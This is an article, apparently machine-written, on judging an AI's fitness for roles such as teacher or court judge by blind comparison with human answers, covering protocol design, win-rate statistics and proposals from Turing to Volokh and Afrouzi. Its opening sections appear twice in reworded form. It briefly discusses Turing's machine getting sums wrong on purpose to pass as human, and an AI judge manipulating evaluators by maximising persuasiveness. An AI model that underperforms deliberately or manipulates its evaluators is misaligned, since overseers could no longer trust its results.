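# Judging an AI's fitness for a role by blind comparison of its answers with human answers

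## How a blind comparison of machine and human answers works

Blind comparison is a method for evaluating an artificial intelligence (AI) system against people. A researcher puts the same question to the system and to a person, removes the names from the two answers, and shows both to a judge, who picks the better one. "Judge" here means the person comparing the answers, not a court judge. The researcher repeats this with many questions and judges to calculate a win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges preferred a given author's answer. The method suits work for which nobody can write out the correct answer in advance, such as giving advice, teaching, reviewing a manuscript for a journal or deciding a legal case.

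### Why an exam score does not settle the matter

An examiner scores an exam by counting the answers that match a key fixed beforehand. This works for the part of a job that consists of knowing things, but not where two competent people can give opposite answers that are both good. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) takes the teaching of contract law as its case. A student might ask why contract law disfavours punitive damages. A good reply picks the considerations that matter, weighs them sensibly and reaches a conclusion the teacher could defend. Another teacher might do all of that and give a rather different answer.

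The rubric for an essay exam is a looser kind of answer key. Its writer decides in advance which considerations earn points, so an answer built on a better consideration that the writer overlooked earns nothing. A comparison avoids this because the judge doesn't need a list of considerations and only has to tell which of two answers is better.

People who build and use AI systems seem to hold a similar view. *More than Marketing?* (2024), an interview study of how practitioners use benchmarks (standardised test sets for AI systems), found that all three groups of participants wanted human evaluation alongside benchmark scores and did not think the scores could replace it. Exams are still useful, because a system that misstates the statute will teach contract law badly, and an exam is an easy way to find that out. But a high score does not show how the system handles questions on which experts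 would disagree.

### Comparative tests and identification tests

Judges in a comparative test say which answer is better, while judges in an identification test say which answer came from the machine. Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950 is the ancestor of the identification test. A machine can do well on one test and badly on the other. Suppose judges spot the machine in nine pairs out of ten because its paragraphs are unusually tidy, but prefer its answer in seven pairs out of ten. The machine has failed to pass as human but has given the better answers. A machine with a perfectly human manner and poor judgement would show the reverse pattern. The comparative result is the relevant one for judging fitness to advise or teach.

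A judge who believes she knows which answer the machine wrote may reward it or mark it down for that reason, an effect that experiments with true and false labels measure. For *GDPval*, a benchmark that OpenAI built from real professional tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) removed model names from the filenames but left the style of the work unchanged. They acknowledge that judges may have guessed the source, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. A researcher can estimate how well the blinding worked by asking judges to guess who wrote each answer after they have recorded a preference. Asking earlier would invite the bias that blinding is meant to prevent.

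### Choosing the role, the questions and the human baseline

The researcher first names the role and the quality that judges are to look for. Salinas and his co-authors chose the role of a law professor answering first-year students in office hours, and the quality was whether a colleague would want a student to receive that answer. Deciding this early guards against a common mistake, in which readers learn that people liked some short answers and conclude that the machine could do the whole job.

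The next step is to choose the questions. A researcher who picks them alone can unintentionally favour the machine, for instance by choosing textbook problems that its training data probably covered. Salinas and colleagues asked sixteen contracts professors to submit eight questions each, two in each of four categories that ranged from recalling a case to arguing about policy, and then selected forty. Patwardhan and colleagues had experienced professionals build tasks from their own past work, and had other members of the same occupation rate how representative each task was. Both teams wanted a set that represents the questions that come up in the role. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions, because the goal is to measure skill across that population. Hand-picked questions are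 never quite a random draw, so the margin of error understates the real uncertainty by some unknown amount.

The human baseline is the people whose answers the machine has to beat and the conditions under which they wrote them. I doubt any other choice in the protocol affects the result as much.

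## How a blind comparison of machine and human answers works

Blind comparison is a method for evaluating an artificial intelligence (AI) system against people. A researcher puts the same question to the system and to a person, removes the names from the two answers, and shows both to a judge, who picks the better one. The researcher repeats this with many questions and judges, then calculates a win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges preferred a given author's answer. The method suits work where nobody can write out the correct answer in advance, such as giving advice, teaching, reviewing a manuscript for a journal or deciding a legal case. "Judge" here means the person who compares the answers, not a court judge.

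### Why an exam score does not settle the matter

An examiner scores an exam by counting the answers that match a key written beforehand. This works for the part of a job that consists of knowing things, but not where two competent people can give opposite answers that are both good. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) takes the teaching of contract law as its case. A student might ask why contract law disfavours punitive damages. A good reply picks the considerations that matter, weighs them sensibly and reaches a conclusion the teacher could defend, but another teacher might do all of that and give a rather different answer.

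Graders mark essay exams with rubrics, but a rubric is still a loose answer key. Its writer decides in advance which considerations earn points, so an answer built on a better consideration that the writer overlooked earns nothing. A comparison avoids this problem because the judge can decide which of two answers is better without such a list.

People who build and use AI systems seem to have reached a similar view. *More than Marketing?* (2024), an interview study of how practitioners use benchmarks (standardised test sets for AI systems), found that all three groups of participants wanted human evaluation alongside benchmark scores and did not think the scores could replace it. Exams are still useful, because a system that misstates the statute will teach contract law badly, and an exam is an easy way to find that out. But a high score does not show how the system handles questions on which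 experts would disagree.

### Comparative tests and identification tests

Judges in a comparative test say which answer is better, while judges in an identification test, which descends from Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, say which answer came from the machine. A machine can do well on one test and badly on the other. Suppose judges spot the machine in nine pairs out of ten because its paragraphs are unusually tidy, but still prefer its answer in seven pairs out of ten. The machine has given the better answers even though it failed to pass as human. A machine with a perfectly human manner and poor judgement would show the reverse pattern. The comparative result is the relevant one for judging whether a machine is fit to advise or teach.

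Blinding can still fail if judges recognize the machine's answer. A judge who believes she knows which answer the machine wrote may reward it or mark it down for that reason alone (the label effect). In *GDPval*, a benchmark that OpenAI built from real professional tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) removed model names from the filenames but left the style of the work alone. They acknowledge that judges may have guessed the source, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. A researcher can estimate how well judges recognize the source by asking them to guess who wrote each answer, but only after they have recorded a preference, because asking earlier would invite the bias that blinding is meant to prevent.

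### Choosing the role, the questions and the human baseline

The researcher first names the role and the quality that judges are to look for. Salinas and colleagues chose the role of a law professor answering first-year students in office hours, and the quality was whether a colleague would want a student to receive that answer. Fixing both early guards against a common mistake, in which researchers find that people liked some short answers and readers conclude that the machine could do the whole job.

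A researcher who picks the questions alone can unintentionally favour the machine, for instance by choosing textbook problems that its training data probably covered. In the law study, the research team asked sixteen contracts professors to submit eight questions each, two in each of four categories ranging from recalling a case to arguing about policy, and then selected forty. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experienced professionals to build tasks from their own past work, and asked others in the same occupation to rate how representative each task was. The aim is a set of questions typical of the role. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, puts this idea in statistical terms by treating the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population, because the goal is to measure skill across that population. Hand-picked questions are never quite a random draw, so a margin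 of error understates the real uncertainty by an unknown amount.

The human baseline is the people whose answers the machine has to beat and the conditions under which they wrote. It probably affects the result more than any other choice. In the law study, individual professors' win rates against the same two machines ranged from 2.96% to 51.15%. If the researchers had recruited only the lowest-scoring professor, they would have reported that the machines won about 97% of the time, whereas recruiting only the highest-scoring professor would have produced roughly a draw.

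A report of a win should therefore state which humans the machine was compared with. If the machine beats novices, it may be useful to someone whose alternative is a novice or nobody, but the result provides little evidence that it could replace a practitioner. Beating a typical holder of the role supports the stronger claim that replacing that person with the machine would, on average, give people answers that judges prefer. Beating the best holders supports a still stronger claim. But if the researcher identifies the "best" human from the same comparisons that test the machine, some of that person's lead will be luck, and the human standard will look higher than it is. Choosing that person in a separate, earlier round of comparisons would fix this.

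The conditions under which people answer matter as much as who they are. Salinas and colleagues asked the professors to be concise, told them to expect each answer to take no more than three minutes to write, and asked them to try to avoid research or long thought. These conditions are a fair match for office hours, but they mean that a winning machine has beaten only what a professor writes in a hurry. A professor with an afternoon and a library might do much better. The professors did know that their answers would be compared with a machine's, which may have raised their effort. Patwardhan and colleagues used a slower and better-resourced baseline, with well-paid professionals who had at least four years in the occupation, and fourteen on average, and who worked on tasks that took an average of seven hours.

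*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) cites a 2018 report of an English-to-Czech system that significantly outperformed the human reference translation, and notes that human translations of the same text sometimes differ considerably in quality. It argues that a comparison only makes sense if the human translations are good, and that researchers should check them before claiming parity. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, lists what a reader needs to know about any human baseline. The list, which isn't specific to chemistry or biology, covers how many people took part, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the machine's.

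### Preparing the answers and collecting the choices

The researcher then collects the machine and human answers. Anyone who generates ten machine answers and enters only the best is testing a machine plus a human editor, so a protocol fixes the model, the instructions and the number of attempts in advance. Salinas and colleagues used default settings and published their instructions to the models in full. Patwardhan and colleagues collected three answers per model for every task and graded all of them. Miller warns against trying to get steadier scores by lowering the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Doing so changes the behaviour under test and can even increase the variation from question to question.

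Length and format also need to be matched, since a judge may favour the longer or better-laid-out answer whatever its content. In the law study, the researchers used the professors' sample answers as a guide and told the models to write 50 to 108 words, ideally about 90, and no more than 155. They also made the typography consistent. They left in encouragement, such as praise for the question, because the professors had used it too. Matching makes the test less realistic, however. If a model would normally write 400 words, the judges don't see the answer a student would get. Matching also limits the model's choice of how much to say, which may be part of good judgement.

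The researcher then removes names and randomises which answers are paired and which one appears on the left. Without random pairing, the strongest machine answers might happen to be paired with the weakest human ones. Random positioning guards against bias towards whichever answer a judge reads first. Salinas and colleagues also ensured that no professor judged his or her own answers. Some of their pairs contained answers from two different machines, so a judge could not assume that each pair held exactly one human answer.

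The outcome can depend on who the judges are and what they read. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) traces much unreliable human evaluation to unqualified judges, small pools of judges and small sets of questions. It suggests screening judges with attention checks and an "exam set" of items whose answers the researcher already knows. In a role with no answer key, an exam set can only test a judge's grasp of the factual part. Judges also need to see a whole piece of work, because they cannot assess a text's coherence from a single sentence. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018) observes that researchers mostly had people judge single sentences in random order.

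The instructions specify which quality judges should compare, and small differences in wording can change the test. "Which answer is more helpful?" and "Which would you sign your name to?" may produce different winners. The law professors had to say which response they "would rather give to a student", considering clarity, accuracy and usefulness but going with their overall judgement. They could also flag an answer as harmful to learning, which is important because a win rate counts a disastrous answer the same as a narrow loss. The time judges spend also varies widely. A comparison took the professors about 45 seconds in trials, whereas judges in *GDPval* needed more than an hour on average.

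The researcher must also decide whether to allow ties. Salinas and colleagues did not, and told their judges that a forced choice gets more information from each vote and that votes on equal answers will split roughly in half. This holds only if nothing else sways the judges. If they see no difference in substance but slightly favour longer answers, a forced choice turns a tie into a consistent lead for the longer answer. If ties are allowed, the researcher must decide how to count them. If 100 comparisons produce 40 machine wins, 20 ties and 40 human wins, the machine wins 40% outright, scores 50% if each tie counts as half a win, and is "at least as good" in 60%. *GDPval* reports results of this last kind, and a reader who mistakes such a figure for an ordinary win rate will think the machine is stronger than it is.

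One reason to have judges compare answers instead of rating each one from one to five is that they may agree with each other more. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* cites 2007 research that found this when people ranked translations instead of rating them on five-point scales. However, a ranking doesn't show how much better one answer is than another. A 60% win rate may come from answers that are slightly better on nearly every question, or from large wins on some questions and large losses on others.

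### Three rules for passing

A win rate needs a pass rule, which says before anyone collects data what result will count as success. Each common rule compares a confidence interval with a draw, that is, with a win rate of 50%. (A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a procedure that captures the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study.)

Under a superiority rule, the machine passes if the whole interval lies above 50%. Under a non-inferiority rule, the researcher sets a margin, say ten percentage points, and the machine passes if the whole interval lies above 40%. The machine may be slightly worse than the human, but not by more than the margin. This rule suits cases where the machine has some other advantage, such as being available at midnight. Under an "indistinguishable" rule, the whole interval must lie within the margin on either side of 50%, here between 40% and 60%.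 "Indistinguishable" refers to the quality of the answers, not to whether judges can spot the machine.

Researchers often claim parity on the weaker ground that they found no significant difference. A small enough study will find none between almost any two authors. If the interval for the machine's win rate runs from 25% to 75%, the result is consistent with an even split, but also with the machine losing three times out of four.

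The margin depends on a judgement about the role that statistics cannot supply. Ten points might be tolerable for a study aid but far too generous for a court judge. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, advise planning a study around the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and stating whether that figure comes from expert opinion, earlier research, or the decision the result is meant to inform. The same advice applies to the margin.

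### From choices to numbers

If judges prefer the machine in $w$ of $n$ comparisons, its win rate is $\hat{p} = w/n$. The textbook 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is $\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$. With few questions this does badly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true scores and found that at 100 questions the supposed 95% interval contained the truth only 92.5% of the time. A machine that wins 20 comparisons out of 20 even gets an interval of zero width. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which the law study also uses:

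$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For 20 wins out of 20 it gives about 84% to 100%, which is much more sensible.

Once several machines and several people take part, raw win rates become hard to compare, because some authors will have met stronger opponents than others. The Bradley-Terry model deals with this by giving each author $i$ a strength $\xi_i$ on a single scale and setting

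$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\xi_j - \xi_i}}$$

A computer then finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded choices. With only two authors, the model adds nothing to the win rate, since the gap in strength is the logarithm of the odds of winning. It is useful for comparing authors whose answers were never paired directly. If a machine beats professor A 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1) and A beats professor B 60% of the time (1.5 to 1), the model multiplies the odds to get 4.5 to 1 and predicts that the machine beats B about 82% of the time.

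*Chatbot Arena* (2024) applied the model to votes on a public website where visitors compare answers from two AI systems. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of that site's rankings, sets out the model's assumptions. The comparisons must be an unbiased sample, and a chain of comparisons must connect every author to every other. Because the model uses a single scale, it also cannot represent preferences that form a cycle. If judges prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for warmth and C to A for brevity, no set of strengths can reproduce their choices. This seems a real possibility for roles that require many different qualities.

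The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which two judges make the same choice. When $K$ judges see one pair and $c$ of them prefer the machine, the agreement rate among them is

$$1 - \frac{2c(K-c)}{K(K-1)}$$

Some agreement comes from chance. Two judges who each prefer the machine 60% of the time, and who otherwise have nothing in common, will agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of pairs. Cohen's kappa subtracts this. With observed agreement $p_o$ and chance agreement $p_e$,

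$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

so that 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction matters most when one side wins nearly everything. Two judges who each pick the machine 95% of the time agree on about 90% of pairs by chance alone, and an agreement rate of 90% would then be no evidence of a shared standard.

To account for ties, Patwardhan and colleagues score a human win as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a machine win as 1. They define agreement between two judges as one minus the absolute difference between their scores, so agreement is 0.5 when one judge calls a tie and the other picks a winner. They consider kappa less directly applicable to such graded scores.

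### Two hundred comparisons from ten questions

Suppose a researcher has ten questions, each with one machine answer and one human answer. Twenty judges compare every pair, which makes 200 comparisons, and the machine wins 120. If the comparisons are independent, the Wilson interval for the machine's win rate runs from about 53% to 67%. Because the whole interval is above 50%, the rate for a draw, the machine passes the superiority rule.

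But the comparisons are not independent. If the machine happened to give an excellent answer to the third question, most of the twenty judges will have noticed, and the twentieth vote on that question adds little to the first nineteen. The standard correction comes from education research, where pupils in one class resemble each other. It divides the number of observations by a design effect,

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

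where $m$ is the number of judgements per question and $\rho$ is the correlation between two judgements on the same question. With $m = 20$ and $\rho = 0.2$ the design effect is 4.8. The 200 comparisons are worth about 42 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 45% to 73%. It no longer excludes a draw. The machine now fails the superiority rule, although it still passes non-inferiority with a margin of ten points.

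Miller splits the variance of a score into a part due to which questions came up and a part due to noise within each question. He was writing about repeated answers by one model, but the same algebra applies to repeated judgements. In the example, the machine's underlying win rate varies between questions with a variance of 0.048, a standard deviation of about 22 points around the average of 60%. Disagreement within a question has an average variance of 0.192, which averaging over twenty judges reduces to 0.0096. The questions then account for five-sixths of the remaining variance, and adding judges cannot reduce that part. At this correlation, ten questions can never provide more information than 10/0.2 = 50 independent comparisons, however many judges the researcher hires.

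The table applies the same formulas to other layouts, always with a 60% win rate.

| Questions × judges per question | Correlation | Design effect | Worth in independent comparisons | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 × 1 | any | 1 | 200 | 53–67% |
| 40 × 5 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 111 | 51–69% |
| 10 × 20 | 0.05 | 1.95 | 103 | 50–69% |
| 10 × 20 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 42 | 45–73% |
| 10 × 20 | 0.4 | 8.6 | 23 | 40–77% |
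| 10 × 100 | 0.2 | 20.8 | 48 | 46–73% |

A thousand comparisons on ten questions do less than two hundred spread over forty.

*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations in practice between 0.00 and 0.20, and Naqvi and colleagues use 0.05 in their worked example, but those figures describe students taught together. For judges comparing the same two answers, kappa is a more direct guide, because it equals the correlation between their choices if all judges favour the machine equally often. A correlation of 0.2 corresponds to about 62% agreement where chance gives 52%, which is rather weak. Judges who share a professional standard ought to agree more than that, in which case each extra judge on the same pair adds even less information. In reading-comprehension benchmarks, where many questions concern one passage, Miller found that allowing for the grouping could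 triple the standard error.

With only ten questions, even the corrected interval is probably too narrow, because the researcher must estimate the variation between questions from ten numbers. Bowyer and colleagues found that in small samples, the usual correction for grouped questions still gave intervals that missed the true value too often. Using 2.26, the multiplier for ten observations, instead of 1.96 in the textbook formula widens the interval to roughly 43% to 77%.

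Using the same judges for every question also makes the comparisons less independent. If the same twenty people judge all ten pairs and some of them consistently favour the machine's style, their choices are correlated across questions. A correlation of 0.05 would reduce the 200 comparisons from the equivalent of 42 independent ones to 38, and a correlation of 0.2 would reduce them to about 30. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found an effect in the same direction in real rating data, where results looked less significant once the analysis tracked each rater across items. Salinas and colleagues allowed for repeated questions and judges when they analysed which features of an answer judges favoured, but their intervals around the win rates treat every comparison as independent. Those intervals are therefore likely to be too narrow, though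 the machines' overall lead in that study is large enough to remain after correction.

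## Proposals to test judgement by comparing anonymous answers

Philosophers, sociologists, computer scientists and lawyers designed tests of judgement long before any machine had much chance of passing one. Nearly all started from Alan Turing's imitation game and changed a part they thought was wrong, such as the question the judge has to answer, the person the machine has to match, or the judge's qualifications.

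### Turing's imitation game

Turing opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) by asking whether machines can think, judged the question too unclear to discuss, and proposed a game instead. In the first version, a man and a woman sit apart from a judge, who exchanges typed messages with both and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the judge, while the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place. He set no threshold for passing. The figure people often quote as the threshold comes from his forecast that, in about fifty years, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions.

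Typed messages hide the players' voices and bodies, so the judge can rely only on their conversation, which can cover almost any subject. Turing saw that the game might be unfair to a machine that thinks well but not in a human way. He replied that this is not a concern if a machine plays well anyway. His reply does not address what to conclude about a machine that fails.

In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the judge asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The player waits about thirty seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Later in the paper, Turing explains that a machine playing the game would get some sums wrong on purpose because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine, whereas anyone hiring a bookkeeper would want accurate sums.

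### The comparative moral Turing test

In *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000), the philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser looked for a way to tell whether a machine behaves morally. They first considered a Turing test restricted to conversation about morality, but worried that it would favour whoever is best at explaining moral choices. A follower of Kant may think that having the right reasons is essential, but a utilitarian cares about the agent's actions and their consequences, and many decent people explain themselves badly.

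Their second version therefore dropped the conversation. The judge reads pairs of descriptions of real actions, one by a human and one by a machine, with every clue to the agent's identity removed, and tries to identify the machine. But a machine that always behaved better than people would be easy to spot, and so would fail. In the third version, the comparative moral Turing test, the judge instead says which agent is less moral. The machine passes if judges do not pick it significantly more often than the human.

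Allen, Varner and Zinser pointed out that a machine could occasionally do something appalling and still pass this test, as long as its other actions brought its overall record up to the human level. They considered a stricter rule, under which the machine must not be judged worse than the human in any single comparison. Even then, the machine only has to match ordinary human conduct, which falls well short of what most people think morality requires. People may also be less willing to forgive a machine than a human for a calculated decision that hurts someone. The stricter rule solves neither problem, because both come from using a human as the standard.

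The word "significantly" also makes the rule lenient when the test is small. With twenty pairs and the usual 5% threshold, the machine would still pass if judges named it the less moral agent in fourteen. A non-inferiority rule would avoid this.

Psychologists have since run versions of the comparative test with members of the public. The identification version still has supporters, including Bohn in *The Moral Turing Test*. In 2024, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot published a critical comparison of that version with Turing's own test.

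### Feigenbaum's test among experts

Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist who pioneered expert systems (programs that encode a specialist's knowledge), objected to the use of ordinary conversation in Turing's game. Conversation requires so much everyday knowledge that a machine can fail for lack of it, however well it reasons. In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003), he proposed testing reasoning in fields where the necessary knowledge is deep but fairly self-contained.

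The organisers choose three fields of science, engineering or medicine, for example astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, the machine plays against an elite practitioner, such as a member of the US National Academy of Sciences, and another elite practitioner judges. The judge sets problems and asks for explanations and theories, as one might with a colleague, and then says which player is the human. The machine meets the challenge if the judge in at least one field cannot reliably identify the human.

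Feigenbaum wanted to test only one part of intelligence, so he could accept that a machine might pass in astrophysics and be useless at everything else. This narrowness is an advantage for someone choosing an adviser or a reviewer, because the test resembles the job. He also set a much more demanding human baseline than Turing, who had an ordinary person in mind.

However, Feigenbaum kept the identification question, so his test has the flaw that Allen, Varner and Zinser had pointed out. A player who recalls every obscure result might look suspicious to a judge who knows what colleagues usually forget. The test would become comparative if the judge said whose answers were better. Salinas and colleagues did roughly this in their study of contracts professors, with expert judges and a single field, though their human baseline was working professors rather than the elite of the profession.

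### Collins and Evans's imitation game

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans use an imitation game to study how well people can learn to talk like members of a group they don't belong to. A judge from the group writes questions for two players, a member and an outsider who tries to answer as a member would. The judge then tries to pick out the member.

The game grew out of a distinction between two kinds of expertise. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field. People with interactional expertise cannot do the work, but have spent so long among its practitioners that they can discuss it fluently and sensibly. Collins was himself an example of interactional expertise, since he had studied gravitational-wave physicists for more than thirty years but was not a physicist.

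In a test reported in 2006, a gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven questions about the field, and another physicist and Collins each answered them. The researchers sent both sets of answers to nine other gravitational-wave physicists. Seven could not decide which set came from the real physicist, and the other two chose Collins's.

Collins and Evans score such results with an identification ratio, the number of right guesses minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of judges, including undecided ones. A score of 1 means every judge found the outsider, and a score near 0 means the judges did no better than guessing. The physicists' score is (0 − 2)/9, or about −0.22. Collins and Evans treat scores like this as evidence of interactional expertise and do not set a single pass mark. They also compare groups and find that colour-blind people, who grow up surrounded by talk about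 colour, are good at passing as people with normal colour vision, while people with normal vision are much worse at passing as colour-blind.

Collins and Evans wanted to separate talking about a field from working in it, so they deliberately used written questions without heavy mathematics, which left out the things Collins could not do. Nine specialists failed to spot someone who could not have done their jobs, which is a serious warning for anyone who uses written answers to test fitness for a role. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of text, so it may well have something like interactional expertise without being able to do the work. Asking judges "whose answer is better?" instead of "who is the physicist?" does not remove this problem, because they would still see only what the players write. The gap between talking about the work and doing it is smaller for a role that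 consists mostly of talking and writing, such as advising, than for one that involves building a detector.

### Volokh's modified John Henry test

The most detailed proposal for a particular profession is in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), where the law professor Eugene Volokh asked what it would take for people to accept an AI as a court judge. He named his test after John Henry, a folk hero who hammered holes in rock for a railway and raced a steam drill that was going to replace him.

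Volokh proposes a test in which a computer program competes with perhaps ten average performers in some field, all doing the same ten or so tasks. If success can't be measured objectively, a panel of about ten experts judges the work without knowing which of it came from the program. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average performer. For legal briefs (the written arguments that lawyers submit to a court), Volokh suggests hiring ten lawyers to write ten briefs each, giving the program the same issues, and asking ten retired judges which briefs persuade them most. He leaves open whether a simple majority of the panel should be enough.

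He chose the average performer because that is who the program would replace. John Henry won his race, but his victory was no use to the railway because it could not have hired a whole team of workers like him. The relevant average depends on the job. A company that employs first-rate translators should compare the program with first-rate translators, and a program proposed for the US Supreme Court should be compared with experienced appellate judges, not typical trial judges. The same test can show when human help stops being worthwhile. Lawyers could start by editing the program's drafts, and clients could stop paying for the editing once a blind panel found the unedited drafts just as persuasive.

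Volokh doesn't define "average" carefully enough. Suppose a panel scores briefs by ten lawyers from 0 to 10, and eight of the lawyers average 8 while the other two average 2. The overall average is 6.8, so a program that scores 7 passes, even though it loses to eight of the ten lawyers. Requiring the program to win at least half of its comparisons with randomly chosen lawyers would avoid this.

Ten tasks are also too few. Suppose each of ten panellists compares the program with each of ten people on all ten tasks, and comparisons on the same task have a correlation of 0.2. A program that won half of those 1,000 comparisons would have a 95% interval of roughly 36% to 64% for its win rate. Volokh's pass rule also has no margin, so a program exactly as good as the average performer would fail about half the time by chance. Using many more tasks and a non-inferiority margin would give such a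 program a better chance of passing.

### Why Volokh thinks persuasion is enough

Volokh's most controversial claim is that a panel assessing an AI court judge should look only at whether its opinions persuade them. ("Opinion" here means the document in which a court judge gives a decision and the reasons for it.) He gets there in stages. Clients who hire a lawyer to write a brief want it to persuade, so persuasion is clearly the right measure for a program that writes briefs. A program that can do this could also draft opinions for a court judge to edit and sign. And if it can estimate how persuasive a text will be, it could go further and choose the result. It would write the best opinion it could for every possible outcome and pick the most persuasive. If $R$ is the set of possible results, $M(r)$ is the most persuasive opinion for result $r$, and $P$ measures persuasiveness, the program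 chooses

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in R} P(M(r))$$

Once court judges found that they almost never had to correct the program's drafts, Volokh would let it decide cases itself, much as a law firm promotes a junior lawyer whose work no longer needs checking. He would want constitutional changes first, and he expects businesses to try AI arbitrators long before anyone has to accept an AI court judge.

Volokh prefers persuasion to correctness as a test because people disagree about which results are correct or fair, and one person may find several results defensible. A panellist can still say whether an opinion convinced her. Volokh counts her as convinced only if she ends up agreeing with the result, since lawyers often praise the craft of arguments they reject. He argues that someone who agrees that a result is legally right can hardly complain that the program judges badly. He concludes in *Chief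 Justice Robots*, a post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that the decision to use AI court judges should depend chiefly on whether their opinions reliably persuade evaluators whom people have chosen for the purpose.

One objection is that the program might manipulate the evaluators. Volokh replies that retired court judges have spent decades listening to skilled advocates and should be good at rejecting improper appeals to emotion. This is plausible for familiar tricks, but he gives no evidence that their experience would protect them against a program built to be as persuasive as possible. Researchers could test this by having the program write an opinion for each side of the same case and showing each opinion to a separate panel. If both panels agreed with the opinion they read, their agreement would be evidence of the program's skill at arguing but not of which side should win.

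For questions of fact, such as whether a witness is lying, Volokh would replace the persuasion test with one that has known answers. He would give the program and several experienced court judges recorded testimony from cases in which the organisers already know the truth, perhaps because decisive evidence turned up later.

### Afrouzi's objection that a verdict needs a basis in reasons

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), Afrouzi grants Volokh everything that a blind comparison could establish, but argues that an AI should not decide cases even if it could predict, word for word, the opinion that a good court judge would have written. No panel could prefer one text to the other, because they would be identical.

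Afrouzi adapts a thought experiment from the philosopher Daniel Dennett about a Martian who understands physics so completely that it can predict everything people do from the positions of particles. In Afrouzi's version, the Martian is a court judge. It works out which ink marks the court's printer would have produced if a human had been presiding, and issues that document, which orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. Tom asks why he has to pay. The document contains legal reasons, but the Martian ruled against him because of where the particles were. Afrouzi then imagines a "syntax monster" that predicts opinions from patterns in earlier texts, and argues that an AI court judge would be in much the same position, because it too would work from correlations. Tom wants a justification for taking his money, and a correlation is not even an attempt at one. A human court judge's reasons may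 be bad, but they are at least the kind of answer Tom is asking for.

Afrouzi objects to prediction only in jobs where people are entitled to a decision made for reasons. The syntax monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets, because the economist also works from causes and correlations. An editor could print the monster's prediction of a critic's book review. Afrouzi does not claim that machines make more mistakes, lack consciousness or fail to understand language.

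Volokh imagines two AI court judges: Hal, which applies legal rules, and Robby, which generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against precedent. If Robby's opinions persuade the panel more often, he thinks it should not matter that only Hal follows rules. He asks an AI judge to give reasons that support its decision, not to explain how it reached the decision. He thinks people are similar, since human judges often cannot say with confidence why they believed a particular witness, and they write an explanation after they have already reacted.

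Afrouzi argues that reasons found after a decision are not enough. In many cases no single outcome is right in advance, so the law needs a process to settle the matter, and the outcome's standing depends partly on that process. He thinks the present process is defensible partly because it decides cases on the basis of reasons. A full human review of every AI decision might restore that basis, but it would also make the AI pointless. He also considers the charge that human court judges do not know their own reasons. If true, he replies, it would discredit human courts without making AI any more suitable. He thinks it is false, because people reason about what is right in conscious thought, which does not reduce to brain cell activity in the way an algorithm reduces to circuit activity.

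That last step is the weakest part of his case. If a brain can reason about law although none of its cells can, Afrouzi needs to show why statistical computation could not produce such reasoning too. He mostly appeals to a consensus among philosophers about the human mind, and sets aside any machine that does have reasons as science fiction. Researchers can test part of the question by changing the legally relevant facts of a case, and then the irrelevant ones, to see whether the verdict changes. Experiments on AI systems deciding legal cases have begun to do this. Afrouzi would answer that behaviour cannot settle what a decision was based on. But people also know human court judges mostly by their behaviour, including what they say about themselves, and he concedes that an observer can only suspect them of the same defect.

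His argument about process is stronger, but it applies more to some roles than to others. A student can ignore a tutor's answer and a client can reject advice, so both can judge the reasons for themselves. Tom has to pay whether or not the opinion convinces him. Winning a blind comparison is therefore a weaker argument for making a machine a court judge than for letting it advise a judge.

### Measuring accuracy in court without persuasion

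Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, is open to AI court judges but thinks persuasion is the wrong measure, because an opinion can be persuasive and wrong. He imagines a father who gets a citation for pushing a baby stroller in a park that bans vehicles. A reader who is sure that the father did nothing wrong reads a brilliant opinion against him and comes to think the case is close, but still sides with him. She then reads a one-line opinion in his favour, which does not change her view. Hasday concludes that the wrong opinion was the more persuasive one.

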